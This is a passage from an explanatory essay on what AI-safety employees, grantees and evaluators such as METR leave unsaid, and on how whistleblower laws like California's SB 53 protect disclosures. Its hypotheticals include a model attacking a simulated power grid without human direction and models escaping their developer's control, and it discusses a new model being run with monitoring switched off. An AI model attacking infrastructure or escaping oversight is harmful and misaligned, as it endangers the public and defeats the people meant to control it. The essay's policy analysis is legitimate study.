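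Income from a few large grants can fall sharply from one year to the next. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Open Philanthropy had given it about $25 million over the years. The tax filing doesn't show whether a funder had turned against Redwood. A grant may have ended on schedule, or Redwood may have recorded several years' funding at once. Redwood had savings to draw on, which a younger organisation might not have.

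The founder of a smaller group, Coordinal Research, described his field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million, but AI companies had released features similar to his group's tools, so the refusal may have had nothing to do with his opinions.

The same essay describes several ties between the funders and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and sits on its board as an observer. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large source of AI safety grants. Critics have also pointed to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had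 influenced a grant. Still, a grantee who wants to call Anthropic reckless has to consider that the people deciding on her next grant may have friends or a former boss at the company, or money invested in it.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn. Anthropic consistently ranks first in its ratings, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the rating method. But SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence of independence. Anthropic may well deserve first place, but SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest that would help a sceptical reader judge whether it does.

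These ties may grow. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the essay values at up to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients. If even a small part of that money goes to AI safety groups, many more of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic will depend on wealth that came from the company.

### What people say they held back

In 2023, the head of a small research group wrote that funders made him very nervous, even though he had worked as a grantmaker and knew many of them personally. Much of the money comes from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He thought upsetting one of its funders could feel like a lifetime ban from nearly every senior position in the movement. A philosopher replied that many people had told him they doubted the movement's focus on the far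 future but had decided it wasn't smart to say so. The philosopher thought they were being rational, since they had little to gain by objecting and potentially much to lose.

After the departures from OpenAI in 2024, a policy researcher wrote that people at the centre of effective altruism had branded groups that criticised AI companies "unilateralist", "not serious" and "untrustworthy". The researcher accepted that some doubts about these groups were genuine, but thought people had amplified them when a group criticised the companies openly. The researcher found it easier to judge the companies after spending time in London and Washington, among people with fewer ties to them.

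The creator of a website that scored the companies on safety partly disagreed. Senior people in the field had been overwhelmingly positive about the site, though he recognised that unhappy readers might not have written in. He also thought most criticism of one of the groups in question was fair. Outsiders can't easily tell whether people distrust a critic for criticising or for doing it badly, and both can be true of the same critic.

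A person working on AI policy accused Open Philanthropy more directly, claiming to have seen it try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. The critic acknowledged that the funder would probably say these were the wrong messengers, for instance because they lacked policy experience.

Some of the pressure comes from peers, and a newcomer to AI policy circles might learn to keep quiet before ever applying for a grant. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published dialogue, one participant recalls people working on AI policy asking for help downplaying their friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other. The other says such people had for years been the loudest in urging others not to talk publicly about extinction, because they feared looking like clowns and, the speaker suspects, wanted to keep the goodwill of AI companies.

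All of this evidence is testimony from a handful of people, some of whom had quarrelled with the funders. Nobody has measured how many grantees hold back criticism or how often a funder has turned someone down for voicing it. The former grantmaker ran a few quick polls on Twitter but warned that the results were "obviously very biased".

### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, objected to the idea that social pressure explains why people in his field sound milder than Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and wrote a book on superintelligence with Nate Soares, says that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. He seemed to think that others preferred phrases such as "a worryingly high chance" largely because of what they could say in polite company.

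Muehlhauser wrote that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to believe that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or be severely disempowered. He was less sure once he took other people's judgment into account. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about the effects of technologies that people don't yet understand. He wanted those who shared Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because he saw the lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

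This is a good reason not to assume that every mild statement is censored, since a speaker who says "probably" may mean just that. But Muehlhauser was recommending grants, not applying for them, so his account of his own speech is weak evidence of whether applicants hold back.

He also answered a more specific charge from Oliver Habryka, who had exposed Anthropic's concealed agreements. Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want the association. He thought the funder would never openly tell grantees to avoid controversy, but would give less and less money to those who didn't take the hint.

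Muehlhauser replied that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre work to other donors, and that its difficulty was finding good projects, not money. He did not mention Good Ventures until a reader noticed the omission and asked. He then confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, though he considered Habryka's claim far too broad. Habryka was therefore partly right, and this information was important for anyone planning such a project.

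Habryka made these criticisms under his own name. He said his organisation could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. If so, he had less to lose than a current grantee, but also more reason to be angry. An academic who writes a blog against effective altruism described a friendlier reception. He said he was regularly invited to speak at its events, and that the community was more open to critics than many others he belonged to.

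Current grantees also criticise AI companies. Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of examples from Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees, although it wrongly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Transformer also criticised the insularity of the circle that funds its journalism. Criticising Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, may be riskier. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff were happy to work with their critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures.

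### Evaluators who need to be let in

METR has largely avoided dependence on a single funder. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. It does accept a good deal of free use of the companies' models, and it gets some money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. Habryka noted that by avoiding Open Philanthropy's money, METR and a related research group took up much of what other donors had to give, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

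Even with funding from elsewhere, METR needs a company's consent to see its records, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next. Neel Nanda described the same kind of repeated game between employees and press offices.

METR has been unusually open about how depending on companies affected its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the public report, but each could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a draft it disliked. METR also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies, and in some cases "refrained from making an unflattering claim". It attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships.

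METR said it left out unflattering claims only when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator should drop indefensible claims, flattering or not, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. Like Petra, who saved her goodwill for larger disputes, METR stood by its main conclusions and gave way on lesser points. The comparisons it avoided would have been useful to a customer or regulator deciding which company to worry about.

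Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

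### METR inside Anthropic

Gyges wrote in September 2026, before METR had published its most searching assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on that assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. METR described its access as "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access covered training methods, computing power, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

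METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR freely share its own highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence behind them, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Mowshowitz noted that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and inferred that METR's full case was stronger than the one it could publish.

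Even so, METR contradicted its host on an important point. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

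Anthropic's public sentence was not false, because it matched the company's best guess. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3. This is a small, well-documented case of selective speech, and the public knows about it only because an outsider read both versions and was allowed to compare them.

METR had criticized the company before. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and questions too badly framed to provide much evidence about overall risk. METR's staff began their work at Anthropic three months later, so METR evidently didn't lose access over the criticism. However, METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and Amodei had publicly named it as an example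 of the outside scrutiny he was promising, so dropping it would have been embarrassing. A small, little-known group could not count on the same treatment.

### Which safeguards let an evaluator criticise its host

The terms of METR's work changed considerably within a year. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

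| | Pilot with four companies | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company stop publication? | No, but it could withdraw silently | Yes | METR mentions only a right to redact |
| What could it remove? | Private information about itself | Anything | Any private information |
| What did METR tell readers about redactions? | Only those it judged highly relevant | That there were none | That Anthropic had made them, and which findings depended on them |

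The right to disclose redactions probably matters most. Without it, an evaluator can publish a conclusion but has to present the visible evidence as if it were complete. If the evaluator can disclose redactions, readers at least know where evidence is missing, and a company that removes embarrassing material must expect them to wonder why. But readers still have to trust the evaluator's description of what was removed.

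An evaluator who faces a veto may also soften a draft before submitting it, as a company's own researchers may do. The October review shows no sign of this, but a softened first draft would leave no redactions to report. Public commitments make it harder to withhold results unnoticed. Anthropic announced in October that METR would publish its results, so people would have noticed if none appeared. A company can leave a pilot without anyone noticing if nobody knew it had joined.

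An evaluator with independent funding can afford to stop working with a company. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial standard fairly well, but it can't fully meet the operational one because it needs the company's data to make an assessment.

METR's staff also seem free to go further than its joint statements. In its review, METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who was not on the review team but had read its report, wrote under her own name that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have "already been crossed". The public gets a better idea of what an organisation's members think when it allows this than when it releases only agreed wording.

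None of these safeguards requires a company to open its records, and Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Mowshowitz endorsed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Anthropic could fight a subpoena in court, but it could not end the inquiry just by withdrawing an invitation.

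## What the law protects and what it leaves out

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often can't name a law that the company has broken, as a nurse who reports falsified hospital records usually can. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, one of the seven who gave their names, told TIME that there were "no rules about a lot of the potentially dangerous stuff".

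The signers made four requests, all addressed to companies and not to lawmakers:

- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Let them raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
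- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request goes furthest because it covers secrets as well as opinions. The signers accepted that employees should try an anonymous process first, but only once their company had a proper one.

The letter contained few details. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article published the same day. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer thought the signers' confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. The signers might also have had little more to tell, and readers had no way to find out which explanation was right.

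### A complaint to the securities regulator

A month later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers tried using an existing law. They had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices how US companies treat investors, about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements with employees. In a letter of 1 July 2024, they urged the SEC's chair to act, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

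They relied mainly on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC. As Whistleblower Network News explains, an agreement that restricts such reports is itself a violation. The SEC can therefore penalise a company that has never enforced its agreement, which matters because a clause can frighten people even if their employer never sues. The SEC has already used the rule against one privately held company.

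The whistleblowers' lawyers said OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. But the exit agreement that Vox published did let signers give information to government agencies. The complaint may have concerned other contracts or earlier versions. The published agreement did make signers give up any reward, which can be large. Someone whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million, which is comparable to the equity some OpenAI employees feared losing.

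In August 2024, Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had sought its permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. The complaint has led to no known ruling. Even if it had succeeded, the rule would have protected only reports of possible securities violations. It would protect Petra for telling the SEC that Halden had lied to investors about a test, but not for reporting that Halden had released a dangerous model after telling investors the truth.

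### Four laws compared

Two measures deal specifically with AI employees. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a bill. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the act itself. In the U.S., the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

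| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU law | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report? | Employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents, and other employees if the company broke the law | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants | Employees of listed companies and of some contractors |
| What can they report? | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, weak security against theft, or failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" | A breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws | Fraud, or a breach of SEC rules |
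| Whom can they tell? | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | The employer or a public authority | A federal agency, Congress or a manager |
| What can they win? | Damages, legal fees and a court order against the employer | Their job back, double back pay and damages | Compensation and other remedies, which vary by country | Their job back, back pay and damages |
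| Can they tell the press? | No | No | Sometimes | No |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. Companies don't always publish how much computing power they used, so an employee may know better than the public whether the law covers her employer.

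Before SB 53, California protected employees who reported a breach of the law, but not those who reported a danger that broke no law. SB 53 protects employees who report such dangers only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An employee who tests models probably qualifies, but a salesman who overhears her describing a frightening result probably doesn't. A court may have to decide how many employees the phrase covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it could cover a large share of a company's staff, including everyone who works on information security, or only a few people on the safety team.

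SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models and look for weaknesses. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in late amendments, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The law also does not protect outside evaluators.

The danger must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

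This leaves out much of the hypothetical case Bullock and Arnold used to argue for whistleblower protection, in which a company releases a model that can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. They put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, far below $1 billion, though it could be much higher if the attacks also disabled expensive infrastructure. Even greater damage might not count if a criminal directed the model, because the attack would have human oversight.

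But the company in their example also misrepresented its test results, and here SB 53 is more useful because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large companies must also follow the safety framework they publish, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Any employee may report a breach of these rules to the government. If Halden promises outside testing before each release in its framework and then skips it, Petra can report that. British law might not protect her in the same situation. However, a company can leave its staff less to report by making vaguer promises.

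SB 53's rules of proof favour the employee. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. This would help employees in disputes where outsiders can't tell whether a firing was punishment. But it might not have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, because much of that dispute concerned contact with outside safety organisations, and SB 53 doesn't include them in its list of those whom employees may tell.

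The fines for retaliation are small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, but the employee would have to file it.

SB 53 also requires large companies to let these safety employees report dangers internally without giving their names. Those who report get monthly updates, and the company's directors see the reports every quarter, though a director accused of wrongdoing doesn't see the accusation. LawAI warns that a company could often guess who wrote a report, particularly if few people could use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

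SB 53 gives officials another source of information, but the public may learn little from it. Reports by employees are exempt from California's public records law, as are the incident reports and internal risk assessments that companies send to the state. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observed that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 mostly leaves that decision with the companies.

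### The federal bill

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of danger without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The act would also protect reports of security so poor that someone might steal an advanced model.

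Federal employees already have a similar protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the standard is decades old and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. Congress has also passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, starting with nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

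An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. No contract could take away these rights or force her into private arbitration. These protections would override much of what made OpenAI's exit agreement frightening, but only for reports to the government or within the company, so former employees could still sign away their right to give a critical interview.

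The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before early January 2027. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of getting a vote. They thought a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which also contains whistleblower protections, met good practice only "to an extent".

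Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte to override state AI laws for three years. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so employees there could lose its protections unless the federal law replaced them or made an exception. Transformer reports that the main proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place.

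### European law

The EU directive covers the widest range of people. Besides employees, it protects contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, although married couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. If Petra's husband also works at Halden, her managers could punish her by retaliating against him.

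In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel through which people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive was not due to cover breaches of the Act until August 2026. Anyone who reported before then had to rely for protection on other laws the directive already covered, such as those on product safety.

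The directive protects an employee who goes to the press if she first reported the problem to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. It also protects her if she goes straight to the press, provided she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would be useless or expose her to retaliation. This protection comes closest to what the 2024 signers wanted.

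To be protected under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee must report a breach, but the directive's definition includes acts that defeat the purpose of a law without strictly breaking it. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so hiding a catastrophic danger could well be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but European employment law would probably do little to help her if her American employer dismissed her there.

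### After Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's staff gained Sarbanes-Oxley's protections against retaliation when the company's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. Staff at Google and Meta already had these protections because they also work for public companies. An Anthropic employee who reasonably believes that the company has deceived its shareholders about a safety test can now tell the SEC, Congress or her manager, and can seek her job back if Anthropic dismisses her for it.

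The law protects employees who report that a company deceived investors, but not those who report only that its product is dangerous. A company that warns investors its product might kill everyone has not deceived them about that risk. Anthropic talks about catastrophic risks more openly than most companies, so its employees may have less to report under this law. They would have a better case if they could show that Anthropic had told investors a particular safeguard worked when its own tests showed otherwise.

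Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a newspaper.

### Three disclosures

Suppose all these laws applied to Petra, Halden was publicly traded, and she reported three problems, each to a suitable government body.

| Petra's disclosure | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU law | Sarbanes-Oxley |
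|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers hid a test in which a model attacked a simulated power grid without human direction | Protected | Protected | Probably protected | Protected only if they deceived investors |
| Halden claims on its website to have run a full test for help with biological weapons, but a manager cut the test short | Protected | Protected if the claim broke federal law or hid a specific danger | Probably protected | Protected only if it deceived investors |
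| Managers ran a new model for two weeks with the monitoring software off, which no law or published policy forbade | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably not | Not protected |

Legislators had cases like the hidden test in mind. A real attack on a power grid could easily injure more than 50 people, and the model needed no human direction. Petra also works on such risks, so SB 53 protects her even if Halden broke no law by hiding the result.

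If the statement about biological weapons was materially misleading, SB 53 protects Petra about as well here, even if her job doesn't involve safety. The salesman could report the statement too, if he knew that the test had been cut short. The federal bill is a little less certain to help, because it refers to breaches of federal law and SB 53 is a state law. But Petra might argue that Halden had deceived its customers, which federal consumer law forbids.

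The monitoring decision is reckless but lawful, and it is the kind of risk that worried the 2024 signers. Nothing happened during the two weeks, and Petra can't say what would have happened if the model had misbehaved. For SB 53 to protect her, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the decision created a specific danger of catastrophe. Under the federal bill, the danger could be smaller but would still have to be specific, and Bullock and Arnold think fears of highly speculative harms would probably not qualify. SB 53 would protect her if Halden had promised in its published framework to monitor every model at all times, even though the risk would be the same.

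None of the American laws would protect her if she told a newspaper about any of the three. The EU directive might protect her if she told one about the hidden test and reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger.

### Why a high threshold leaves smaller concerns exposed

A severity threshold protects the disclosures people are already most likely to make. In the earlier example, Petra's expected loss from raising a problem was 6 units after Halden fired three of her colleagues. Without legal protection, she would still report the dangerous release (importance 20) but not the shortened safety test (importance 3).

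Now suppose a new law would compensate her for 80% of her loss if it covered her report. She is 90% sure that it covers the dangerous release, so her expected loss from reporting the release falls to about 1.7 units, and she reports it. But she thinks there is only a 10% chance that it covers the shortened test, so her expected loss from reporting the test falls only to about 5.5 units, and she still says nothing about it. She would have reported both if she had been 90% sure that the law covered the shortened test too.

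Severity is also a poor measure of expected harm. A danger with a 90% chance of injuring 40 people would injure 36 on average but fall short of SB 53's threshold of more than 50, while one with a 1% chance of injuring 1,000 people would injure 10 on average and could qualify. Because the threshold applies to a single incident, a model that seriously injured 30 people every week in separate accidents would not meet it, even though it would injure 1,560 people in a year.

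People also have to judge how serious a danger is before they speak. LawAI worries that this will discourage potential whistleblowers, because the harm from a new kind of AI risk is very hard to predict. An engineer who knows only that one test looked bad may have part of the evidence for a catastrophe, but she can't show that without what her colleagues know.

There are still good arguments for a threshold. Reports may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, and each person who reads one could leak it. An Attorney General's office with few AI experts might also miss a report about a dangerous model among hundreds of complaints about minor issues such as flattering charts. A narrower bill is also easier to pass. Late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its coverage, and the bill became law with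 Anthropic's support.

These arguments apply more strongly to the press than to officials who must keep secrets, and hardly at all to a manager who already knows the secrets. It would make sense to set a low threshold for telling a manager, a moderate one for a regulator and a high one for a newspaper. Britain's law on protected disclosures works roughly like this. New York already protects employees who report a danger to public health or safety, even one that threatens a single person, according to LawAI. The federal standard for government employees has also lasted for decades without requiring a minimum number of victims. A threshold as high as California's therefore seems unlikely to be necessary, at least for confidential reports.

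### A lawsuit against xAI

The clearest court case so far relies on California's older law. Devin Kim, an engineer who had led work at Elon Musk's xAI, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, rejected his calls for safety measures and abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately comment, and the lawsuit gives only Kim's side.

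xAI fired him more than three months before SB 53 took effect. His lawyers therefore couldn't rely on its protection for people who warn of a catastrophic danger, and had to connect his warnings to illegal conduct. They wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. If a court accepts this, the older law may protect more safety warnings than the signers of the 2024 letter feared. If it doesn't, the case will be a good example of the gap they described.

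No court is known to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower terms. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must report each year to the legislature and governor on disclosures received from the safety employees the law covers. The reports will contain only combined, anonymous information, and won't include employees who didn't report a concern because they thought it was too small to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

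## What the silences have in common and what they do to the public record

Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports to officials about grave dangers. What the public hears about everything else depends on the pressures on employees, grantees and evaluators.

| Case | Source of the pressure | Could outsiders see it? | What speaking could cost | What went unsaid | What ended the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
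| OpenAI's exit agreements | A contract backed by a threat to equity | Not until May 2024 | Vested equity, often worth millions | Any criticism, even from public facts | Press reports, after which OpenAI released most signers |
| Anthropic's severance agreements | A contract in return for money | Not until mid-2024 | Possibly a lawsuit | In Nanda's case, a worry about racing | An outsider's post, after which Anthropic let signers talk |
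| Google DeepMind's British contracts | A condition of the job | Not until autumn 2026 | A lawsuit | Mostly unknown | One engineer's defiance, and Google's promise not to enforce the ban against former staff |
| Safety researchers in interviews | Press officers, and managers' goodwill | Only if a researcher describes it | Future interviews and internal influence | How reckless some of them think the race is | Partly, an open letter that company leaders supported |
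| OpenAI staff after the 2026 dismissals | The example of three colleagues | They saw the dismissals but not the full reasons | A job | Perhaps routine problems | Nothing so far |
| Google's review of papers | Lawyers, press staff and managers | Not until staff leaked emails and drafts | Publication, and in Gebru's case a job | Legal and social risks of Google's products | Leaks to reporters |
| Grantees | A funder's discretion | They can see who pays, but not the effect | The next grant | Doubts about funders and their allies | For some, having no grant left to lose |
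| METR's pilot study | The need for access | Yes, because METR disclosed it | Access to company records | Some unflattering claims and comparisons | Nothing so far |

In the three contract cases, the companies backed down soon after bad publicity, although in Anthropic's case the publicity was at first about OpenAI. A manager's irritation or a grantee's guess about what a funder wants to hear is harder to undo than a written term, which a company can cancel with an email. Concessions also don't always last. In 2021 Google promised to relax its review of papers, but by 2025 DeepMind had reportedly introduced a stricter one.

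The pressure on METR may be as strong as some of the others, but it probably misleads people less, because METR's readers know that it left out some unflattering claims and can allow for that. Before May 2024, people reading a former OpenAI employee's views on the company had no such warning.

The column on what went unsaid is the least reliable. Outsiders usually learn what someone was holding back only when that person says it or a colleague leaks it, so the table overrepresents silences that somebody has at least partly broken. It cannot include silences that nobody has mentioned, and these cases don't show whether those concern more or less serious matters.

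### How much an outsider can infer from silence

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 20% chance that Halden has a serious safety problem. Assume that Petra would know about such a problem and never raises a false alarm. If she says nothing, the journalist should become less worried, by an amount that depends on how likely she would have been to speak up if there were a problem.

Imagine 1,000 companies like Halden, of which 200 have a serious problem. If people in Petra's position reveal such problems 90% of the time, 180 come out and 20 stay hidden. The journalist hears nothing about those 20 or about the 800 sound companies, so the chance that a quiet company has a problem is 20 in 820, or about 2%. If people reveal problems only 30% of the time, 140 stay hidden, and the chance is 140 in 940, or about 15%. In general, if the starting probability is p and the chance of speaking about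 a real problem is r, the probability after silence is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

A person's silence can be good evidence against one problem and almost no evidence against another. Petra might reveal a dangerous release 90% of the time but a flattering chart only 5% of the time, because the chart isn't serious enough for her to speak up. If the journalist initially thought each problem had a 20% chance of being real and then heard nothing from Petra, she should lower her estimate to about 2% for the dangerous release and 19% for the chart.

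Employees of one company often face the same pressure to keep quiet, so silence from ten of them may be little more reassuring than silence from one. Suppose the journalist initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a problem, and each employee has a 30% chance of revealing a real one. One employee's silence lowers her estimate to 15%. If the employees act independently, all ten would keep quiet about a real problem only 3% of the time, and their silence would lower her estimate to less than 1%. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that an exit agreement silences everybody, and that without one each employee would speak 75% of the time. Each still has a 30% chance of speaking overall, but all ten would keep quiet about a real problem slightly more than 60% of the time, and their silence would lower her estimate only to 13%.

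She would learn more from the silence of one person free of that pressure, such as a contractor who never held equity. If the contractor also had a 30% chance of revealing the problem, his silence would lower her estimate from 13% to between 9% and 10%, more than the silence of Petra's nine colleagues did together.

Nobody has measured how often AI employees publicly reveal the problems they know about. If one person assumes they do so 90% of the time and another assumes 30%, the two can reasonably disagree about how safe a company is when its employees have reported no problems.

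### Audiences that assume the worst

A suspicious enough audience can sometimes force people to disclose what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a merchant selling closed boxes that could each hold zero to 100 apples. The merchant knows the number and cannot lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. A vague answer gets him only the price of the smallest number his words allow, so he tells them the true number.

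Grossman found that this works even when there is only one seller, who will never meet the buyers again. Under his assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, because sellers would already disclose everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who may conceal data about a product but may not misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the missing information is very bad, so his best response is to disclose everything.

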